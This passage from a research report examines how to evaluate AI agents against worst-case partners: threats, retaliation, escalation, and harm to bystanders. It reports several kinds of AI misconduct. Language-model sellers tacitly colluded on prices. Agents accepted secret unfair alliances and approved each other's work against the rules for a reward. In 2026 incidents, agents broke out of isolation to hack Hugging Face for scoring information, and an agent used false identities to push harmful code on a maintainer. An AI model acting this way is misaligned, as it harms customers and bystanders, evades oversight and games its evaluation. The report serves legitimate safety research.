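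The prisoner's dilemma shows both effects if nobody knows when it will end. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability $w$, and that the agent cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for ever. A partner that always cooperates expects $4/(1-w)$ in total. One that defects from the start expects 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one. Cooperating is at least as good if

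$$\frac{4}{1-w} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{w}{1-w}, \qquad \text{that is, if } w \ge \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The prospect of punishment can keep a selfish partner cooperating even if the game is more likely to end than continue after each round.

A single mistake can undo this. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident in the first round, the other copies the defection in the second, the first copies that in the third, and so on. Each player alternates between payoffs of 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 when they could have had 4. A more forgiving agent that retaliates only after two defections in a row would end this cycle at once. But a partner that defects every other round could then exploit it indefinitely, averaging 4.5 while the agent averages 2.

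Punishment meant to deter and punishment out of vengefulness look the same while the game continues, but they can be distinguished once there is no future behavior to deter. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) describes a suitable test. Two players start with 100 points each and decide at the same time whether to give the other 50, which is doubled. The model learns that it gave and its partner didn't, which leaves it with 50 points and the partner with 200. It may then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, and the interaction ends there.

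A model that gives up points to punish its partner makes both players worse off. This is evidence of vengefulness, but not proof, because an agent that always punishes so that others know what to expect from it would do the same.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it an open problem which punishment policies would avoid reinforcing vengefulness while leaving AI systems capable of deterrence. An agent known to lack spite might also receive worse offers from competitors. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* raises this objection but argues that the effect would probably be small, because other agents may not know enough about an agent's preferences to react to them. That seems plausible for strangers, but it is weaker for agents that run on a widely used model, because anyone can test how spiteful that model is.

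### A threat in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The agent holds 10 and its partner holds nothing. The partner may demand 3 and threaten to do damage if the agent refuses. If the partner carries out the threat, the agent loses 6, the partner loses 1 and a bystander loses 4.

There are two kinds of threatener. An opportunist threatens only for profit, so it doesn't threaten an agent it knows will refuse. A committed threatener always makes the threat and always carries it out if the agent refuses.

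| Agent's policy | Partner | Agent | Partner | Bystander | Agent and partner together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | Either kind | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Refuse | Opportunist | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Refuse | Committed threatener | 4 | −1 | −4 | 3 |

Conceding gives the agent a worst-case payoff of 7, compared with 4 for refusing. Joint welfare is the same either way when the partner is an opportunist, and 7 points higher with conceding when the partner is committed. Conceding never ends in conflict, but refusing a committed threatener does, because both sides would have done better with payoffs of 7 and 3 than with 4 and −1. Refusing looks better only if the evaluator measures how much the partner can gain, since the most profitable partner takes 3 from an agent that concedes and nothing from one that refuses.

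Which policy pays on average depends on the partners. If a share $k$ of the threateners is committed, refusing earns the agent

$$10(1-k) + 4k = 10 - 6k$$

and conceding earns 7. Refusing is better when $k$ is below one half, that is, when opportunists outnumber committed threateners. In general, refusing pays when $k$ is less than the demand divided by the harm, here 3/6. A threatener that asks for only 1 makes conceding the better choice as soon as a sixth of the threateners are committed. If the agent gives the bystander's loss the same weight as its own, refusing a committed threatener costs 10 instead of 6, and the threshold for a demand of 3 falls from 50 to 30 per cent.

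A test with a fixed set of partners treats $k$ as given, but the agents' policies help to determine it. Suppose a threatener must commit itself before it knows whom it will meet, and a share $r$ of agents refuses. Commitment then earns it 3 from each agent that concedes and −1 from each that refuses, an average of

$$3(1-r) - r = 3 - 4r$$

The threatener's expected gain from committing is positive as long as fewer than three quarters of agents refuse. Each refusal makes commitment less attractive and so protects other agents, but the agent that refuses bears the damage alone. An evaluator who trains agents to do well against the worst threatener will produce agents that concede, and committing to threats is profitable in a market full of such agents.

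Whether the committed threatener is an admissible partner depends on which limit the evaluator uses. Carrying out the threat is bad for the threatener, but its strategy is a best response to an agent that concedes, because it then never has to carry out the threat. The best-response limit of Lauffer and colleagues therefore admits it. If the evaluator admits only partners that do best against the evaluated agent itself, the agent that refuses gets 10 and the agent that concedes gets 7.

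### Making threats less harmful

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how a player can gain by limiting its own choices. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises Schelling's view that credible deterrence depends on communicating resolve and limiting one's own future options, as well as on strength. In the example, a threatener that is free to reconsider after a refusal won't give up 1 point for no gain, so the agent can safely refuse. The threat works only if the threatener has committed itself in advance to carrying it out. The agent can likewise commit itself never to give in. If both do so, the result is 4, −1 and −4. Hammond and colleagues note that the same power to make commitments serves both coercion and defence.

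A surrogate goal, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, makes the failures of a contest less harmful without ending the contest. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a threatener who tells its target to leave a market or suffer $100 worth of negative advertising. The target instructs its agent to care just as much about the threatener burning $100 of its own money. The threatener can then threaten to burn money instead, with the same chance of getting its way, but if the agent refuses, nobody suffers from the advertising.

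In the numerical example, an agent that refuses half of all committed threateners gets 5.5 on average, and the threatener gets 1. With a surrogate goal, the threatener burns 1 of its own points instead of doing the damage. It still gets 1 on average, while the agent gets 8.5 and the bystander loses nothing. Unlike a commitment never to give in, a surrogate goal doesn't make the threatener worse off, so it has no reason to resist. It also doesn't require anyone to judge which side has the stronger position.

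The scheme depends on the threatener believing that the agent cares equally about both threats. Even then, the threatener is indifferent between them and may choose the harmful one. Making the agent slightly less willing to yield to harmful threats would remove the indifference, but the agent would then refuse a threatener that ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, more often than its owner wanted. Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that the matching harmless threat is hard to define when the original would have involved a third player. A spiteful partner poses a further problem because it wants the harm itself and gains nothing from a harmless substitute.

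Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. These are agreements that leave every player at least as well off, however the original game would have gone. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the game of chicken as an example. If both players dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. An agreement to toss a coin for the better role gives each player 3 on average, so if both players expect to win, both will turn it down.

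Sauerberg and Oesterheld add a move in which the second player concedes, making the payoffs 8 and 0 whatever the first player does. The second player would never choose this in ordinary play, because swerving always gives a higher payoff. But the two can agree to play a symbolic game first, writing "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and let the result determine what they really do.

| Written choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
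|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In three of the four new results, the second player concedes and the first hands over part of the 8. In the fourth, they draw lots between a real crash, with a 5/12 chance, and swerving together. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the strategic situation is unchanged and both players should write down what they would otherwise have done. Whatever that is, the agreement leaves neither worse off.

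This argument assumes that players never choose a move that is worse for them whatever the other player does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. It also needs commitments that bind both sides and, in this version, payments between them. Without payments, a two-player game has no such improvement if the players might already reach two different outcomes on the frontier, even if they can commit to destroying some of their own payoff. Chicken without the extra move is one such game. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) starts from the agents' programs. If both programs allow renegotiation, they replace a wasteful outcome with one that is better for both agents.

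Two players who both write "dare" still end up with −2 each, which is conflict under the definition. An evaluator will therefore see the benefit of such an agreement by measuring the size of conflicts, but not by counting how often they occur.

### Language models under threat

Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals on 101 written scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or face damaging rumours. Each scenario has two other versions. In the second, the threatener threatens to burn its own money, and in the third it makes a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The models answered each scenario 20 times.

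| Method | How well responses to the two threats matched | Change in behaviour outside threats |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt explaining the goal | Much worse than the others | A bit over 5 per cent with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Training on example responses | Best | About 9 per cent |
| Three separate prompts: detect the threat, translate it, respond | Close second | 1 to 5 per cent |

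The three-prompt method gets its result because the model that finally responds sees only an ordinary threat and doesn't know that the harm isn't real. The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024. Nobody in its scenarios adapts to the agent, so it doesn't show whether a threatener would believe that the agent has the surrogate goal.

In preliminary trials, some models never gave in to any threat, while others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that models treat every threat as real because people in the training texts rarely make threats without reason. The team changed the prompts to suppress both habits before the main experiment. An evaluator looking for an agent's worst threatener should include pointless threats as a control, since an agent that yields to them isn't weighing the threatened harm.

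An earlier paper, *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), looked at hostile negotiators. Six language-model agents negotiated a building project with five open issues and 720 possible deals. Each party had secret scores and a minimum it would accept, and a deal needed the agreement of five parties, including the project's proposer and its funder. When all the agents were told to compromise, GPT-4 agents with the best prompt reached a valid deal in 81 per cent of games.

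In other versions, one agent was either greedy but still wanted a deal, or a saboteur that scored more if the talks failed. The saboteur was told to isolate one party by pushing for deals that party would oppose. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that the others sometimes gave a greedy agent more of what it demanded, and that a saboteur could form a coalition against its target. Only the hostile agent's instructions changed, so the comparison isolates the effect of one bad partner. It provides little evidence about unprovoked conflict, because the other agents were told to be accommodating. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

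### Retaliation, envy and attack

Several later experiments measure what a model does after someone behaves badly. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 language-model agents with 1,017 people. Each participant had 10 points and watched one player divide 30 points with another, then decided whether to give up between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The division did not harm the participant, and nobody would meet again.

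People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as the price of punishing rose. The models punished more often than people, and their rate jumped as soon as the division moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. They were also less sensitive to the price. At the highest price, punishing a 16–14 split destroys 25 points in response to a shift of one point. The study uses the equal split as a baseline to separate provoked from unprovoked punishment. In a second experiment, most of the models punished far more if they first had to rate their own emotional state, so an evaluator who adds such a question can raise the amount of punishment measured.

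*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested retaliation directly, in a game where players pay into a common fund and can then pay to deduct points from one another. It correlated the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlation was close to zero for models of every size, between −0.13 and +0.12. Some agents did punish, and the 32-billion-parameter model targeted low contributors, but being punished didn't make them punish more.

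These findings are compatible, because in the first experiment the models enforced a rule about other people's money, while in the second they could have taken revenge for themselves and mostly didn't. But a correlation over one round would miss revenge that comes later.

One game in *neuralFOMO* (2025) suggests the opposite. A Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters cooperated at first, but after its opponent made an aggressive move, it gave up four of its own points to lower the opponent's score. The paper calls this envy, a concern for relative position, but one transcript can't distinguish envy from revenge. Offering the model the same choice against an opponent that is ahead but has done nothing hostile would test which it was.

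Attacks without provocation also occur. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put two agents in a simulated world that was running out of energy, where each could share energy or attack the other to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in 16.7 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game. The five other models, including two versions of Claude, never attacked under either prompt. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition.

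In the paper's example, the agent that was attacked had merely failed to answer a message. The attack was clearly unprovoked, but it may not be conflict under the definition, since an attacker that survives by taking the other's energy is better off. The outcome may be on the Pareto frontier even if the victim loses everything, just as it is when one player defects against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma. Counting attacks is therefore a different test from searching for conflict.

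### Simulated crises

The highest-stakes experiments cast language models as national leaders. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which agents ran eight simulated countries, and all five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the agents chose among 27 set options over 14 simulated days and that no model de-escalated over the course of a simulation. With a neutral start, the first hostile moves are a fair sign of unprovoked escalation, but later moves reflect both the models' own tendencies and their reactions to one another.

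Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises over 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models saw only verbal descriptions, without numbers, of the 30 actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side signalled a nuclear threat in every game, and both did in 95 per cent of games.

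| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear attack | Games that reached strategic nuclear war by its action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 did not choose strategic war in either of the two games counted in its 14 per cent. In both, the simulation replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one, as it sometimes did to represent an accident. Gemini chose strategic war once.

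No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest option any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of actions. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18 per cent of actual uses of tactical weapons. This looks like strong evidence that these models answer threats with threats, but it would be stronger with a comparison to how often the same models de-escalate after an ordinary move.

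The scenarios also encourage escalation. Every game begins in a crisis, some of the leaders are described as risk-tolerant or unpredictable, and every game ended with a winner. When one side's win is the other's loss, a model has little reason to look for outcomes that are better for both. Payne's results describe how models behave in a contest that somebody must win, so they don't establish a general tendency toward conflict.

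Circumstances mattered as much as the opponent. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it did so every time and won 75 per cent. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time frame as well as the scenario and the opponent, though he notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effects can't be fully separated. In a worst-case search, a partner that looks harmless in an open-ended game may therefore provoke a disaster in the last round of a game with a deadline.

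Reputation made conflict worse in some games. GPT-5.2's opponents learned that it showed restraint and pressed harder, and some were surprised when it escalated at the deadline. Claude did what it announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than announced 70 per cent of the time in the middle range. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. In Schelling's account, credible threats should deter, but in these games credibility seems to have made the models more confident in the risks they were taking.

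Payne's simulated accidents come closest to a controlled provocation. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, so the opponent faced an escalation that nobody had chosen. Comparing the opponent's next move after accidents, after deliberate escalations and after quiet turns would show how much of the fighting was provoked. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, but there were only 21 games, so the comparison would be rough.

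## The partner that helps the agent harm bystanders

If the bicycle maker's agent accepts cheaper, untested brakes, the customer can neither stop the deal nor punish the companies for it. To test whether an agent protects bystanders like this customer, an evaluator has to look for the partner whose deals with the agent leave them worst off.

### Harm and its baseline

Write $u_b(a,p)$ for what the bystanders get when the agent $a$ meets the partner $p$. The lowest value that any admissible partner can bring about is their worst case. A low value isn't necessarily harm, because the bystanders might have had little anyway. Harm is the shortfall from a baseline:

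$$h(a,p) = \beta(p) - u_b(a,p)$$

One possible baseline $\beta(p)$ is what the bystanders would have had without the agent. Another is what they would have had if the agent had acted differently with the same partner, for example by doing the best it could for the bystanders.

These baselines can lead to different conclusions. If a human buyer at the bicycle maker used to insist on tested brakes, then an agent that accepts untested ones harms the customer by either baseline. But suppose the company is new and could not have opened without the agent. Some customers may prefer a bicycle with untested brakes to no bicycle, so the agent has not harmed them by the first baseline. It has harmed them by the second, because it could have asked for the test.

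Harm to bystanders also differs from harm to the partner. The supplier can refuse a bad contract, retaliate or leave, and its losses already count in joint welfare. What hurts the supplier may even help the customer. Melting Pot proposes tracking the returns of background players, but they are not bystanders in this sense either, because they make their own moves.

### Two sellers and their customers

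The three-round prisoner's dilemma can describe two sellers setting prices, where cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means charging a low one. The sellers' payoffs stay the same. The customers' gains below are invented.

| Prices in a round | Sellers' payoffs | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| One low, one high | 5 and 0 | 6 |
| Both low | 1 and 1 | 10 |

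When both sellers move from low to high prices, they gain a total of 6 and the customers lose 10. Checking the eight sequences of partner moves again gives the worst case for the customers.

| Agent's strategy | Customers' gain if the partner always defects | Lowest customers' gain | Partner that causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 30 | 18 | Always cooperates |
| Tit-for-tat | 26 | 0 | Always cooperates |
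| Always cooperate | 18 | 0 | Always cooperates |

The constant defector was the worst partner for every agent's own payoff and for the joint total, but it is the best partner for the customers because it keeps its own price low. An evaluator who tested tit-for-tat only against the constant defector would record a customer gain of 26 out of a possible 30 and would miss that two tit-for-tat sellers charge high prices in every round. Tit-for-tat and always cooperate would also score 100 per cent on a test that counts how often an agent cooperates with its own copy, although the customers get nothing when both copies cooperate in every round.

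Restricting the partners to best responses leaves the customers' worst cases at 18, 0 and 0. The restriction excludes a seller that always charges a high price, because a low price always earns more in the last round. It still admits sellers whose strategy is a best response to some other opponent but keeps the price high with the evaluated agent. If the evaluator admits only partners that earn the most they can from the evaluated agent, the customers gain 30 with always defect, 18 with always cooperate and 6 with tit-for-tat. Under that rule, tit-for-tat ranks first for its own payoff and the joint total but last for the customers.

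The baseline also affects how much of the harm is attributed to the agent. When tit-for-tat meets a seller that always cooperates, the customers get 0. They would have got 18 if the agent had priced low, and 30 if both sellers had. With 30 as the baseline, even always defect is assigned a harm of 12 with this partner, although it charges the lowest price it can. Most pricing experiments use this competitive outcome as the baseline, which works well for judging a market but poorly for judging a single seller, because it includes the other seller's choices.

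### Prices set by learning programs

Collusion is cooperation among players at the expense of others. Economists usually distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they don't. In a 2020 experiment, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had pairs of programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much each action will earn. They could not communicate, yet they learned to keep prices above the competitive level, to punish a program that cut its price, and then to return to the high price.

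Economists doubted that firms would rely on Q-learning because it learns slowly and competitors can easily exploit it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, avoided the long training by putting GPT-4 in the same market. Two agents each saw the last 100 rounds of prices and their own sales and profit, and were told to maximise long-run profit. They could not message each other, and their instructions did not mention collusion. Both of the prompts tested, each in 21 runs of 300 rounds, led to prices above the competitive level.

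One prompt stressed long-run profit, while the other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The first led to higher prices, and profits came close to what a monopolist could have earned. When asked directly, agents given the first prompt also answered that lower prices sell more, so missing information does not explain the difference. Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

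Later experiments have extended this to other markets. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and prices averaged 12 to 32 per cent above the competitive equilibrium. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which language-model firms with a lasting memory divided several markets between themselves without exchanging messages.

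Real markets also provide some evidence. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting programs widely in 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, margins in places with two stations rose by 28 per cent when both had the software, but did not rise when only one did. In this case at least, the harm to drivers required a second participant that cooperated.

### The worst partner in a mixed market

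Most of these experiments let a model play copies of itself. Lee (2026) varied the partner in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds, each run by one of four inexpensive models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and a DeepSeek model, all with little or no reasoning before they answered. Lee ran 20 markets for each possible group of four copies of one model, 20 for each group of two copies each of two models, and 20 with all four models. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows the average price over the last 50 rounds.

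| | with Gemini | with Claude | with DeepSeek | with GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.29 | 2.08 | 1.82 | 2.06 |
| Claude | 2.08 | 1.91 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| DeepSeek | 1.82 | 1.56 | 1.51 | 1.55 |
| GPT | 2.06 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 2.62 |

Buyers fared worst when Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek was paired with Gemini, and when GPT was paired with another GPT. Prices were at the monopoly level when Claude was paired with Gemini but well below it when Claude was paired with DeepSeek or GPT, so an evaluator who tested Claude only with those two would have missed the monopoly pricing. In single-model markets, profits were clearly higher with Claude or Gemini than with DeepSeek or GPT, but the differences between Claude and Gemini and between DeepSeek and GPT are uncertain. The evidence that mixing Gemini and Claude raises profits above what either achieves alone is weaker, because the result is not statistically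 significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Profit is a poor measure of harm in these markets. Lee scores collusion from 0 for competitive profit to 1 for monopoly profit. The GPT market scored −0.15, which looks like fierce competition, but its average price had drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying. By Lee's formula for the customers' gain, customers get 1.02 per round when four sellers charge the competitive price, 0.36 when they charge the monopoly price, and 0.07 when they charge 2.62. The sellers' total profit doesn't rise steadily with the customers' losses across these prices, so an evaluator who measures collusion by profit can miss the market that harms customers most.

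Gemini, the seller that raised prices, opened at 3.00 in every run and then came down. Its partners settled slightly below it and took more of the sales. Of the four models in mixed markets, DeepSeek earned most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. A search for the partner that profits most from the agent would therefore tend to pick a different seller than a search for the one that costs customers most.

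By contrast, a partner that an evaluator adds to make a test harder for the selling agent often protects buyers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that three language-model sellers kept prices 36 per cent above the competitive level, four kept them 11 per cent above and five only 3 per cent. Adding a Q-learning seller prevented lasting coordination, because it could not interpret the patterns that the language model used as signals. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the comparison of the two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profit brought prices close to that level, and adding a competitor that priced at random pushed them below it.

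### Collusion or parallel pricing

A high price does not by itself establish collusion. Two petrol stations may raise their prices together because crude oil costs more. Two programs may also get stuck at a high price because neither has tried a lower one, and some economists argue that this explains much of the Q-learning results. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* addresses this objection in its own setting by switching all the firms to best responses, which brought the market back to equilibrium within six steps from every state it had reached. This shows that the market could return to equilibrium, but not that the models could identify how to get there.

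Reactions to a price cut are better evidence of collusion. A colluding seller keeps its price high because it expects others to do the same, and lowers it for a while if they don't. Fish and colleagues found this pattern, with a response that faded over several rounds. To test whether concern about price wars raised prices, they reset runs to an earlier round and replaced the agent's written plan with one sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In the three-round game, tit-for-tat reacts like a colluding seller and always cooperate does not, although the customers get 0 from both in the worst case.

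Lee's markets mostly lack this pattern. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude cut their price in response to a rival's new undercutting only about one time in five. Four of the 20 Gemini markets were stuck at a price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, but it looks more like a shared mistake. A mistaken seller may correct the mistake as it learns more about demand, while a colluding seller will probably get better at colluding. The difference doesn't matter to customers who pay 3.00 today, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the agent will behave with other partners.

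Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so tacit coordination between programs may be lawful no matter how much it costs customers. Hammond and colleagues add that existing law may not yet cover some forms of AI collusion. An evaluator who counts only unlawful conduct would therefore miss most of the cases above.

### Accomplices that can talk

Collusion leaves more traces when sellers can write to one another. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran a market with five sellers and five buyers, all language models, over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 dollars to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90. The buyers were not strictly bystanders, since they made bids, but they could not see the sellers' messages.

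| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can't send messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Sellers can send messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages, and a warning that an overseer reads them | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages, and pressure from the chief executive | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | 96.16 | 450 |

The sellers asked for more when they could talk, but they earned less in total because fewer trades took place. The buyers faced higher prices and missed purchases. Each of the first two conditions had ten sessions, and their uncertainty ranges for price and profit overlap, so this comparison is only suggestive. The effect of pressure is much clearer. A message that threatened to decommission sellers with thin margins raised the price by almost 6 dollars, and adding the overseer hardly changed that. In this market, the person who gave the orders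 harmed the buyers more than the other sellers did.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents would take on an accomplice. In two four-player games, they offered models a private channel or secret advice to share with one other player, and told them that this was unfair to the rest. The tool worked only if the chosen partner agreed. They define collusion as an outcome in which the partners gain and the other players lose, compared with the same game without the tool. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98 per cent of the time, and many acknowledged the unfairness in their explanations.

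Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every such offer. When the offer didn't mention unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the advice 90 per cent of the time, while Claude accepted the channel 100 per cent of the time and the advice 49 per cent of the time. Four newer models did the same. A model that accepts a neutrally worded offer may not realise that anyone will lose by it, so its acceptance is weaker evidence of its values than the other ten models' acceptances are. The result is still useful for a worst-case search, because the most dangerous partner will probably describe its plan in neutral words.

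Whether the offer led to collusion depended on the partner. GPT-4.1 always accepted the secret advice, but in 97 per cent of cases it chose Claude as its partner, and Claude refused, so only 3 per cent of its alliances started. An evaluator who watched only the games would have seen almost no collusion by GPT-4.1 and could have taken it for an honest player. Alliance members did gain at the other players' expense in the games, but only with four small models.

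A partner can also influence an agent's behaviour after the partner is gone. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), two agents checked each other's work under a rule that allowed them to approve it only after reading a complete record. The record never fitted into the messages they could send, so the rule required them to reject the work every time, but the reward favoured approval. Once a pair had begun to approve anyway, Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh one and stopped the reward. The remaining agents from three models still approved in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of cases, while the newcomers never did. When the reward continued, newcomers from a different model began approving too within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

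Wiping the memory of both agents ended the habit completely. An evaluator who tests every agent with an empty memory will therefore miss what it has learned from earlier accomplices. The harm in this experiment was mostly potential, because the work was usually correct. When Cahyono allowed full records and planted faulty work, the colluding agents approved it in only 2 of 135 cases. He also tried to run the same test in pricing markets but abandoned it because fresh agents did not price competitively, so he could not tell whether uncompetitive pricing was a learned habit.

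### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attacking agents were trying to learn how the test would score them, and many had tasks that could not be solved by permitted means.

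The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they believed it would help the group and were inclined to help their "peers". Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents in contact while the attack was under way quickly joined it. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. No hostile partner took part, and this behaviour would have scored very well on a test of cooperation among agents. Wijk and colleagues caution that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, including copies of a model that had taken part, and that these agents sometimes made errors.

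The second case comes from *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. The report describes a security exercise that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious one, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting damage.

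Here too the agent was pursuing its own task, and the report describes no partner that provoked it. But there were willing helpers. One agent publicly left offers of collaboration, and later agents used what it had left. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it can't say how far the agents believed the people were real. The maintainer was a bystander who was drawn in and had to act to protect the project's users.

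The two incidents show a route to harm that an evaluator would not find by making the other agents more hostile. Neither was a worst-case test, and both arose under unusual conditions, so they don't show how often such things happen. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. It adds that the messages between such agents may be indistinguishable from harmless ones. An evaluator who only reads transcripts may then miss an alliance, which is a reason to measure what happens to the people outside it.

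### Whose losses count

To compute the worst case for bystanders, an evaluator has to list them, and nobody designing a security exercise would have listed a particular volunteer. Leaving someone off the list can lower the total harm and also lead the evaluator to pick the wrong partner. Suppose one partner leads the agent to a deal that harms the customer by 2, and another leads it to a deal that harms a neighbour of the factory by 10. If only the customer is on the list, the evaluator will select the first partner and report a harm of 2.

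One remedy is to define the limits of what the agent may affect and count every effect beyond them, whoever suffers it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues similarly extend protection to anyone the agents can affect. Setting limits would have covered both incidents without a list of who might be harmed. It doesn't cover the two sellers' customers, because those agents are allowed to set prices. For harm through permitted actions, the evaluator still has to name the people affected and estimate what they lose.

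Competition also leaves some people worse off, which raises a different difficulty. If a new bicycle shop opens and charges less, the old shop loses trade. Compared with a world without the agent, the new shop's agent has harmed the old shop. An evaluator who counted that loss would reward agents for keeping prices up. In the three-round game, when one seller always defects and the other always cooperates, the cooperator loses 12 points and the customers gain 18, compared with both sellers keeping prices high. The evaluator could count this as a harm of 12, a benefit of 18 or a net benefit, depending on whose gains and losses are included. Competition law mostly protects customers, rather than protecting rivals from lower prices. That is a reasonable starting point, but the evaluator has to state the choice.

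Refusing to cooperate can hurt bystanders as much as cooperating can. Suppose the two companies discover a fault in their brakes, and cooperating means sharing what they know about it. The companies' payoffs are the same as before, but riders gain 10 in a round when both share, 6 when one does and 0 when neither does.

| Agent's strategy | Lowest gain for customers when cooperation keeps prices high | Lowest gain for riders when cooperation reveals a fault |
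|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 18 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 6 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 18 |

The constant defector is the worst partner for the riders, and the agents rank in almost the reverse of their order in the price game. The strategies and the companies' payoffs have not changed, so an evaluator cannot use them alone to determine which agent is safer for outsiders.

A good agent would have to distinguish unfair offers from fair ones, and Zeng and Rudzicz tested this with a control. They offered the same models useful tools that were open to all players on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B, which had refused every openly unfair offer, accepted the fair tools every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools as well.

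## Which worst case supports which safety claim

Suppose a developer offers the bicycle maker a negotiating agent and advertises it as safe among other agents because months of testing found no partner that could exploit it. The developer needs only one number to make this claim, but whether it is true depends on what "safe" means and for whom.

### From hard to exploit to safe

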